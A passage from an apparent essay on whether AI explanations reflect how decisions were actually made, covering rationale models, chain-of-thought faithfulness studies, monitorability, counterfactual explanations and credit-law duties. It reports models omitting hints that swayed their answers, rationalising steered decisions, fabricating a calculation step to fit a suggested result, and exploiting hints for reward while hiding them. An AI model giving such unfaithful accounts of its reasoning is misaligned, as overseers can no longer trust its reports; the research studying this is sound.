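| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News articles (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Medical evidence (Ev.Inf.) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup posts (20News) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Product reviews (Elec) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

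Every score is above random guessing, though one by only about 0.1 points. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing in the design prevents the predictors from relying on the patterns, not that they did. Random guessing is also easy to beat, because even a selector that isn't encoding the decision will leave different patterns for positive and negative reviews if people tend to put praise and complaints in different places. In a second test, counts of commas, capital letters and similar details predicted the decision slightly better when taken from the marked words than from the full text. For the original design on IMDB, the figures were 57.8% and 51.2%.

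A selector can also decide covertly without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is disappointed only that the film is so short. Suppose the classifier has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and the selector has learned to mark the kinds of words that human annotators mark. The selector decides on "negative" because of "Iran", but marks "disappointed" because people rarely cite a country as a reason. The predictor reads "disappointed" and returns "negative". The user then concludes that the classifier simply misread one word, although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision.

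Whether a set of marked words is misleading depends on what readers take the marks to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone might attribute to such a set. They group most of these claims by whether the marks serve as a summary made before the decision or as evidence offered after it.

| Claim about the marked words | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They support the decision | | Yes |
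| The system selected them after it decided | | Yes |
| They are sufficient for the decision | Yes | Yes |
| The system selected them without regard to the decision | Yes | |
| The system selected them before it decided | Yes | |
| They include all the information behind the decision | Yes | |
| The pattern of marks is enough for the predictor | | |
| They explain nothing | | |

Readers are unlikely to infer the last two, but select-predict allows both and guarantees none of the other six. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reverse the order, in a design they call predict-select-verify:

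1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. The selector looks for words that support this decision.
3. The predictor classifies those words alone, and the system accepts them only if the decision is the same.

This guarantees that the three claims in the evidence column are true. The selector can't affect the decision, because the predictor has already made it. The explanation also doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas select-predict models often made more errors than ordinary classifiers, in one case about three times as many.

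Many sets of words can pass the third step, so Jacovi and Goldberg look for those that explain why the classifier assigned one category rather than another. For example, their classifier labelled a news article about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology, when the correct label was business. Without the headline, it labelled the article as business. Restoring "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change the label back to science and technology.

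Predict-select-verify guarantees that the evidence is sufficient for the decision, but not that it caused the decision. Suppose the two-check lender refuses Ana on her full record, and the selector then offers her short file as evidence. With the payment record blank, M is 0, so the backup check detects the short file and the program refuses her again. The short file passes verification even though it had no influence on the original refusal. The method still represents the order correctly, because it presents the evidence as found afterwards.

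### How Claude added 36 and 59

Language models explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and no designer controls how those sentences relate to the steps that produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and compared its explanation with the steps it used. They traced those steps with attribution graphs, which show how the model's internal features contribute to one another.

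The graph had two main routes that ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum by combining features for a number near 36 and a number near 60, which led to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair, like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

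The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the graph contained no such step. That graph came from the sum written as a bare calculation. A second graph, for Claude's answer of 95 in this conversation, had the same features.

The reply is wrong about the order as well as the steps. In the school method, the tens can't be added until the 1 is carried. In Claude, the two routes ran in parallel and combined only at the end.

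An experiment on another prompt supports the account of the addition table. The feature for a 6 and a 9 was also active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it had to work out the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. They suggest that the method Claude describes differs from the one it uses because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and people who write about addition describe carrying.

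This example covers one sum in one model, and other models may add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix, which doesn't resemble the school method either.

### Three questions about a chain of thought

Claude gave its account of carrying after its answer, so the account couldn't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, is a harder case. The model processes this text as it continues writing, so the text can affect the answer, and because it comes first, it appears to have done so.

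We can ask whether the model had fixed its answer before it wrote the text, whether the answer depends on the text, and whether the text mentions what influenced the answer. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other two. Suppose the officer who disliked Ana writes a memo about her missed payments and gives it to a clerk, who carries out whatever the memo recommends. The officer had decided before writing, but the outcome still depends on the memo, because a memo recommending approval would have got her the loan. The memo also leaves out the officer's dislike of her.

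### Whether the answer came before the text

To find out when a model settles on an answer, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what its internal activations reveal with what its text reveals. They used two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

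- A probe trained to predict the final answer read the activations so far.
- The researchers cut the text short and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model read the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference in how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy grew through the text, so a value near 0 means that they grew at the same pace. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier test and 0.012 on the harder one. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its mismatch was smaller on the harder test but still present.

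The comparison slightly favours the probe, because it always had to choose an answer and the reader could decline to guess. But the reader could also decline on the hard questions, where DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no mismatch, so this can't explain the whole difference. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easier test and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy. Much of the written deliberation on easy questions therefore came too late to affect the answer. Some of the deliberation was genuine, though, because passages where the model backtracked or had a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a great deal.

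In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for decisions that models make before they generate any text. They studied whether two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an outside tool, such as a search engine, or respond without one. They applied a probe to the activations just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case in which the model went on to call a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe correctly distinguished them more than 90% of the time in all four pairings of model and test set. Its prediction at that point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases.

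To find out whether this information affected the decision, they also intervened. They averaged the activations for cases with and without a tool call, took the difference v between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the activations h:

new activations = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. At the strongest settings, the push reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, test set and direction. A similar push taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

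The written reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. A user asked one model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool set the volume. Without the push, the model wrote that it couldn't play music and told the user so. After the push, it wrote that perhaps the user wanted the song, that the available tool set the volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

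This is good evidence that text can rationalise a decision that something else caused, but weaker evidence that the decision was complete before the text began, because the researchers kept pushing the model while it wrote. Qwen3-4B was also easier to push when it wrote out its reasoning. On one test set, the strongest push towards a tool call succeeded in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. The text may therefore have helped the push change the decision, rather than only rationalising the decision afterwards.

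An early guess can also differ from the final answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) therefore cuts off the model's reasoning after each sentence, makes it answer, and sorts the results into three stages: no confident answer, a confident answer that the model later abandons, and the final answer. The method excludes questions that the model can answer correctly without reasoning, since an early settled answer to those would be expected.

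### Whether the answer depends on the text

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by replacing the reasoning with dots in 20 pairings of models and tasks. In 18 of them, at most 20% of the answers changed. The largest exception was Google's Gemma 2 9B on a task about sports, where 52% changed. The researchers conclude that for most of these pairings the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

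They then replaced the reasoning with an argument for a wrong answer, and this changed more answers. On a task about spotting anachronisms, it changed over half of every model's answers, even though the models' own reasoning helped their accuracy least on that task.

The two results are consistent if the models can reach an answer either through the text or without it. Removing the text then has little effect because the other way remains, just as the backup check would still lead to Ana's refusal if R were set to 0. The removal test therefore shows that the models could have reached their answers without the text, but the text may still have influenced those answers when it was present.

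Damaging one step at a time is more precise. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined a category of step that had seemed unnecessary in other tests. The researchers replaced one such step with a passage of the same length from another problem and kept the rest of the reasoning. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no change. Damaging a neighbouring step or a random one lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 2.1 points respectively. This suggests that the steps in that category were indeed unnecessary, but the losses from the other steps were small too. Most answers stayed the same when any single step was damaged, perhaps because the rest of the text contained the same information.

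Models can also repair damaged reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied cases in which a model read corrupted reasoning and still gave the right answer. Models, especially larger ones, could still do this when the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted reasoning, so they must have used that text rather than solved the problem afresh. If a model's answer stays the same after someone damages the reasoning, that is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored the reasoning.

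### Whether the text mentions what moved the answer

Researchers can test for omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a user favours one answer, and looking at the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. If the model's reasoning in those cases never mentions the hint, it has left out something that affected its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct outcomes, which made the models acknowledge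 hints only modestly more often before the gains levelled off. When such training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

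These rates depend on how acknowledgements are classified. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

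In those studies the hint is in the question, where the model might treat it as an instruction. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead puts the hint at the start of the model's own reasoning. If the answer then omits something it included without the hint, the researchers ask the model why. The design tests both whether the hint influences the answer and whether the model admits it.

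A reverse test starts with the reasons a model gives. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026), Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi tested six models on 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. For each question, the model gave an answer and cited about five clinical concepts. The researchers then removed the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked again, a simpler version of Matton and colleagues' method. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

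In one example, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, which GPT-4o-mini attributed to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not, so Bolla and colleagues call the facial features "cited but unused". This label claims more than the test shows. A textbook case usually has several signs that point to the same diagnosis, and the model can reach that diagnosis without any one of them even if it used them all. By the same test, Ana's missed payments would be "unused", although they caused her refusal.

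This may also explain why the proportion was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), since a clear case is both easier to answer correctly and more likely to contain spare evidence. Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them later.

Chance, on the other hand, could have raised the figures. When the researchers asked the same question ten times with some randomness, the least consistent model repeated its answer only 73% of the time. If the removal test involved similar randomness, that model would have changed at least a quarter of its answers with nothing removed, which is close to the 28% of concepts reported as influential for it. The study is a useful warning against taking a list of clinical reasons at face value, but 23.3% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of those reasons the models used.

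### Training models to report influences

If models often leave out what influenced them, perhaps training could teach them to include it. In July 2026 Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this with two models of eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
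2. The researchers insert a word or phrase and the model answers again in a separate conversation. The insertion counts as influential if the answer changes.
3. In a new conversation, the model receives the altered question with its own answer filled in, and writes an explanation.
4. Training rewards the explanation if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that had no influence.

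In one example, the researchers ask a model why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model might answer "to be helpful". If the researchers insert "secretly" and the model switches to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

The score is the correlation between influence and mention:

score = Corr(insertion changed the answer, explanation mentions it)

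Unlike the acknowledgement rate in the hint studies, this measure penalises a model that mentions every insertion. Suppose 100 insertions were influential and 100 had no effect. A model that mentions 75 of the first group and 25 of the second scores 0.5, while one that mentions all 200 scores 0.

The untrained models scored close to 0. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.536 and Qwen 0.404. After training on insertions such as a teacher's opinion, they scored 0.664 and 0.607. Scores reached 0.691 on types of question not included in training. The skill transferred poorly between the two kinds of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training only on inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer. Cheah and colleagues also trained models to predict, with a yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but their explanations still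 tended to deny the influence.

The researchers labelled the influential insertions only once, before training, so some of the improvement may come from the trained model's decisions shifting towards those labels rather than from better reporting. Their method of detecting mentions looks for forms of the inserted word, so it can miss a paraphrase.

Here the explanation always comes after the decision, so it is not part of the decision sequence, but it can still be faithful. It remains unclear how the model produces a faithful explanation. The model processes the question again when it explains, so it may repeat some of the original steps. It may also have learned which kinds of words tend to influence its decisions, as an outside observer could.

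### Influence on the answer and the internal sequence

Tests that change a prompt or a text show what influences a model's output, but critics object that they do not show the steps inside the model. Cheah and colleagues cite Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Bolla and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural, not mechanistic. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) justifies relying on behaviour on the practical grounds that internal mechanisms are hard to interpret directly. The study looked for signs such as a model giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supporting it with different reasoning each time. It used no planted hints.

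The objection is correct about tests that change only the input, which can't tell the lender from its twin.

Tests that change the reasoning text get closer to how the decision was made, because the text lies between the question and the answer, but they can mislead about timing. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that when a model reads a finished chain of thought, it mostly gives whatever answer the text explicitly states. Suppose a model works through five steps, each depending on the one before, and ends with "the answer is 12". A researcher then alters the third step but leaves the last line alone, and the model still answers 12. The third step looks irrelevant, but the model may have needed it to reach 12 when it first wrote the text, and the test only examines how the model reads the text once it is complete.

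Probes avoid this problem by measuring the model's internal activity while it writes, but they can detect information that the model isn't using.

Still, influence tests can refute an explanation even when they can't confirm one. If a hint changed the answer but the explanation attributes the answer entirely to the merits of the question, the explanation is wrong about the cause, whatever the internal steps were. The objection therefore does little to weaken the evidence that models omit influences. It is a much stronger objection to claims that a model's reasoning matches its internal sequence because the model passed such a test.

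### Tasks that need written steps

One reply to the objection is that a model can't solve a hard enough task without writing steps down, so the text would have to be part of the sequence that leads to the answer. A language model runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text, which limits the number of operations it can do one after another before it writes something. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a way to calculate an upper bound on this number, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through readable text.

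Suppose a model can do at most 100 operations in a row between one written word and the next, and a task needs 1,000, each dependent on the last. The model can't do the whole calculation without writing anything, so it needs at least ten runs through its layers and has to pass intermediate results through the text at least nine times. If the task needs only 80 operations, the model could finish before writing a word, and everything it wrote might play no part in reaching the answer.

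The experiments broadly fit this picture. The near-zero mismatch for DeepSeek-R1 on graduate-level science is the best evidence, because the probe could not predict the answer until the model had written some of its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues also found that a probe could predict more of the final answers at the start of the reasoning for larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family, as one would expect if those models needed the text less. In the clinical study, harder questions had a higher proportion of influential concepts, though the hardest group had only 23 questions. None of this proves that the steps were strictly necessary, and a question that one model can answer only by writing out steps may be easy for its successor.

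The bound also depends on how a model works. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that its version of the measure has grown slowly in open-weight models, largely in line with the number of layers. A new design could change it much faster. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that passes intermediate states between its rounds of computation and, unlike most language models, doesn't write strictly one word after another. The estimated bound is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can read the intermediate states, and 28.6 times if they can't, in which case far more of the decision sequence could happen unobserved.

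Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for its new model GPT-6 Astra, in a model card quoted by The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. However, OpenAI suggested that the risk of the model evading monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

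Even when an answer depends on a written step, the model may have chosen that step to fit an answer it already had. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that someone had worked out the final result as 4. Claude can't calculate such a cosine directly. The attribution graph showed that it divided the suggested 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made it less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different result, Claude's reasoning led to that result instead. But when the task needed the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out, it correctly found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever result they suggested.

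## How much of the sequence an explanation must contain

The two-check lender handles Ana's application in so few steps that the bank could list them all in its letter. A neural network takes far too many steps to list, so any usable explanation of its decisions leaves out most of them, and someone has to choose which to include.

### Rules for choosing what to state

One rule is to state the smallest set of facts that was enough for the result. Ana's case has two such sets, because her missed payments and her short credit file were each enough for a refusal on their own. The rule doesn't determine which one to state, and the same tie arises for the twin and for the version with parallel checks.

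The tie disappears if the facts must also determine the results of both checks. In the two-check lender, M = 1 guarantees R = 1, B = 0 and a refusal, whatever the value of F. F = 1 guarantees the refusal but neither check's result. In the twin, only F = 1 determines both results. When the checks run in parallel, M and F are both needed to determine them. The revised rule gives the right letter for each program, but the bank has to look inside the program to apply it.

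Another rule uses the contrast in the question, since people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than something else. Lewis's essay on causal explanation suggests answering with a part of the actual causal history that would not have belonged to the history of the alternative. If Ana asks why the bank refused her rather than lending to her, her missed payments qualify because they led to the refusal and could not have led to a loan. Her short file doesn't qualify, because it didn't contribute to the refusal.

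Many explanation tools contrast inputs instead, comparing the applicant with someone the system approved. The lender approves only people who have neither of Ana's problems, so this comparison lists both. The explainer has to know the causal history already to get the right answer from a contrast.

A broader rule is to state every step at which the decision could have gone differently. This rule is hard to apply because the result depends on how an auditor treats the backup. Neither check qualifies if the backup is free to take over, but the payment check does if the auditor holds the backup's result at its actual value, as the Halpern–Pearl definition allows.

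A looser reading includes any point where the program could have taken a different route, even if it led to the same result. The letter would then read: "You had missed payments, so our program did not count your short credit file, and it refused the loan." This is probably the best letter for Ana, because it gives the cause and warns her about the backup reason, her short credit file. But in a large network, almost any operation could have sent the calculation a slightly different way, so the rule doesn't shorten the explanation until someone has grouped the operations into steps.

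| Rule | Two-check lender | Twin | Parallel checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of facts that was enough for refusal | Either problem | Either problem | Either problem |
| Smallest set that also fixes both checks' results | Missed payments | Short file | Both problems |
| Differences from an approved applicant | Both problems | Both problems | Both problems |
| Differences that belong to the refusal's causal history | Missed payments | Short file | Both problems |
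| Checks that could have changed the result, with the other held at its actual value | Payment check | File check | Neither |
| Smallest change that wins the loan | Remove both problems | Remove both problems | Remove both problems |

### Counterfactual advice and causes

The last row of the table is the counterfactual explanation, in the sense common in explainable AI. The smallest change that would get Ana the loan is to remove both problems, because either one alone leads to a refusal. "You would have got the loan with no missed payments and a longer credit file" is true, and she could act on it. But as an explanation of why the bank refused her, it includes her short credit file, which played no part in the decision.

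The philosopher Sam Baron uses Woodward's definition of a direct cause to examine what explanations of this kind convey about causes. He sets two standards. A method meets the lower one if all the information it gives is causal, and the higher one if it also never leaves out a cause.

Baron argues that counterfactual explanations meet the lower standard. When an explanation describes a change to several inputs that would change the output, we can treat those inputs as a single variable. Intervening on that variable while everything else stays fixed changes the output, so the group is a cause. If no input in the group is a cause alone, each is still part of a cause. In Ana's case, missed payments and a short file are together a cause of the refusal, and the short file is part of that cause.

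This guarantee depends on Baron's variables being only the model's inputs and output. If an auditor adds the backup's result as a variable and holds it at 0, changing M alone gets the loan approved, and the short file is no longer needed. Baron wants to identify what caused a model's output on a particular run, but inputs and outputs aren't always enough to do that.

Counterfactual explanations fail the higher standard because the usual methods look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. If either a slightly higher income or a much lower debt would have won the loan, the applicant hears only about income. Baron imagines a bank that exploits this by always counting a change of race as larger than a change of income, savings or debt. An applicant whose race affected the decision would then never learn of it. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025)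 describe a similar case, in which a bank tells a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, but deliberately withholds that it would have approved her if she were a man.

Baron's remedy is to give people two lists. The first contains every input that was a cause, alone or in combination, perhaps as a searchable database, and helps people contest a decision. The second contains practical changes that help them get a better decision next time. He concedes that nobody has shown that the first list can be computed in practice. With 20 inputs there are already more than a million possible groups, and each group can take many values. The list also needs a rule to exclude groups that contain unnecessary inputs, since changing M, F and a postcode that the program never reads would also get Ana the loan.

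Even a complete list would not answer her question, because the twin and the parallel version would produce the same list. In both cases, missed payments and a short file would be listed as parts of a single cause, with no others.

### Explaining by beliefs and goals

Some philosophers deny that an explanation needs to follow the sequence. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) starts from how people explain their own decisions. A council might say that it banned tall buildings because it wanted to preserve local recreational facilities and believed the ban would protect them. People don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains as well. Zerilli argues that if a machine takes over a person's job, the same kind of explanation should normally be enough to judge its decisions.

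Such an explanation must be brief, and it must let people predict what the system will do. Zerilli's clearest example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is enough for us to reject the classification. He claims only that treating the classifier as though it had beliefs helps people predict and understand it, not that it literally has them.

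Zerilli accepts a good deal of idealisation in explanations. Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending uses criminal history and age, which correlate with race, but does not use race itself. An explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading, but he still thinks it would be valuable if it predicted the tool's scores accurately.

For Ana, the explanation would be that the program treats missed payments or a short file as a sign of risk and aims to avoid risky loans. This predicts every decision and is all she needs to judge whether the bank's policy is sensible, but it doesn't show which of the two problems led to her refusal.

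Zerilli's own standard seems to require that. He says we can call an action justified only if we know that the cited factors were actually operative, by which he means that we could reliably predict the same outcome from them if events were replayed. Ana's short file passes this test because the program refuses everyone with a short file, but the program did not use it in her case. Prediction can confirm that a factor is sufficient without showing that the system used it.

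He accepts that some cases call for a deeper explanation, including malfunctions, correlations that nobody can make sense of, and very simple systems, whose workings we can reasonably expect to see. Under the last of these exceptions, Ana could demand a full account from the two-check lender, but perhaps not if the lender used a neural network that had learned the same two checks, even though her interest in the answer would be the same.

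*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* objects to the comparison with people. Someone who gives a reason for a decision often tries to follow it in later decisions, even if it poorly explained the first. An explanation tool attached to a model has no such effect on the model. This is a fair point about conscientious officials, but having to give a reason does little to protect Ana from the loan officer who disliked her and looked for a pretext.

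### Whether explainable AI gives reasons

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects Zerilli's starting point. Views about what it is to explain an action by the agent's reasons fall into two main families. On the first, the reasons are states that caused or disposed the agent to act. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount to the normative attitudes involved. On the second, giving reasons means showing the decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own perspective, which requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff concludes that what the tools provide is better described as causal explanations. Talk of reasons could also lead users to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

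Lawyers have made a related complaint about the many explanation tools that build a simple model to imitate an opaque one after it has decided. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, call such tools "insincere-by-design". Several different explanations may fit one decision, and none of them need be its actual basis. Such explanations therefore can't support blame and often can't guide action. Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees, although these are sometimes less accurate.

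The two-check lender is one of these readable models, so a bank using it can write Ana a correct letter. But the bank could still run a standard attribution tool on the model and tell her that her two problems were equally responsible.

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* answers critics who hold that only a being with motivations can justify a decision. It argues that human motives are hidden too, so the law should look at the quality of the reasons, not whether they motivated anyone. This may be right when a court wants to know whether a refusal is defensible. Either of Ana's problems would justify refusing her under the bank's policy. But a good justification may have had no influence on the decision, so this reply doesn't help anyone who wants to know what happened. If Graff is right, a causal account is the only kind of explanation that the system itself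 can support.

### Useful advice and fair outcomes

A more practical objection is that applicants need advice more than a history of the decision. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected applicant who receives a list of 100 important features, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough to get the loan. Advice can also be better than a correct but narrow letter. If Ana's letter cites only her missed payments, she won't learn from it about the backup check.

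But advice about the next application may not help Ana contest the last one. Suppose a court had already banned lenders from refusing people because their credit files are short. The twin refused her for that reason, while the two-check lender refused her because of her missed payments. The advice would be the same in both cases, but she would have a much stronger complaint against the twin.

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) says people may want explanations to check that a decision was fair, to keep some control over their lives, or to find out whether a system could harm society. She argues that these aims require information about what made a difference to the decision, and in many cases about reasons, which may be difficult or impossible to extract from opaque systems. She recommends evaluating the outcomes instead. According to the research group MINT's summary,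 *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg also doubt the case for a general right to explanation, because they consider such a right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

A regulator could compare refusal rates between groups and find a disparity that no applicant could detect from an individual letter. The lender and its twin have identical outcomes, so a regulator who cares about the policy's overall effects can reasonably treat them alike, but Ana is complaining about one refusal.

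### Mathematical explanations

Another objection is that the system may contain no causes to report. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that a machine-learning model is an abstract object. The same model can run on many computers, so it is not identical to a physical process on any one of them. Strictly speaking, the causes are in the computers rather than the model, so explanations of the model's behaviour should resemble explanations in mathematics.

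Buijsman keeps most of the apparatus of the causal accounts. The output still depends on the inputs and the model's internal parameters, in that it could have been different if they had been. Woodward's conditions on interventions also largely hold when the word "cause" is removed. The arrows in the lender's graph then represent mathematical dependencies, but an arrow still runs from R to the backup in the lender and from the backup to R in the twin, so the bank must still get the arrows right.

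The abstract model also cannot explain every individual decision. Buijsman grants that it matches the running program only if there are no bugs or malfunctions. If a memory fault changed R from 0 to 1 for someone with a clean payment record and a long file, the program would refuse them even though the abstract model approves them, and only the causal history of that run could explain the refusal.

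Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, makes a different case for looking beyond causes. Her example is Nora, a competent job applicant whom a company's algorithm rejects. Nora could ask any of five questions about the rejection:

1. Which of her features caused it?
2. Which features were correlated with it?
3. Which statistical assumptions and optimisation goals shaped the training?
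4. What role did the training data play?
5. Which measurable features did the system use to represent her?

If staff turnover is expensive, for instance, the company might define a good employee as one who stays for a long time. That choice affects every decision the algorithm makes, but a record of how it processed Nora's application wouldn't show it. Ana might ask why the bank counts a short credit file against people, and none of the lender's steps contains the answer. So some good explanations lie outside the decision sequence. This is a reason to ask people what they want to know, but if they ask about the steps, the explanation must still describe them correctly.

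### What the law requires

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", though listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may not omit a principal reason, but it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can therefore leave out the steps that connect the causes to the decision.

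The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 that applied these duties in full to complex algorithms. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that the Bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025. A final rule of April 2026 then removed from Regulation B the "effects test", which concerns practices with discriminatory effects. Neither change affected the official interpretation or the duty to send accurate notices.

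The interpretation lets lenders choose their own method of selecting reasons and gives two examples. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those at or slightly above the passing score. Suppose a clean payment record and a long file are each worth one point. If 20% of applicants have missed payments and half have short files, as before, the averages for all applicants are 0.8 and 0.5. Ana scores 0 on both, so her missed payments come first. That is correct for the two-check lender but wrong for the twin. Compared with applicants at the passing score, who have neither problem, she is one point short on both factors, so the two problems tie.

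Methods like these suit scorecards that add up points. The interpretation has a separate provision for systems in which one factor triggers an automatic denial, and it requires the creditor to disclose that factor. This provision probably applies to the two programs. If so, the bank must cite missed payments when it runs the lender and the short file when it runs the twin.

European law puts more weight on the procedure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person in this position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The court held that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description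 of every step would meet this standard.

The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Whichever program the bank ran, changing either fact alone would have made no difference for Ana, and changing both would have won her the loan. But the procedure "actually applied" to her differed between the lender and the twin, so a bank that offered only the counterfactual would follow the court's suggestion while leaving out part of what the court said she could demand.

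Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the data-protection rules may matter more for a fully automated refusal like Ana's.

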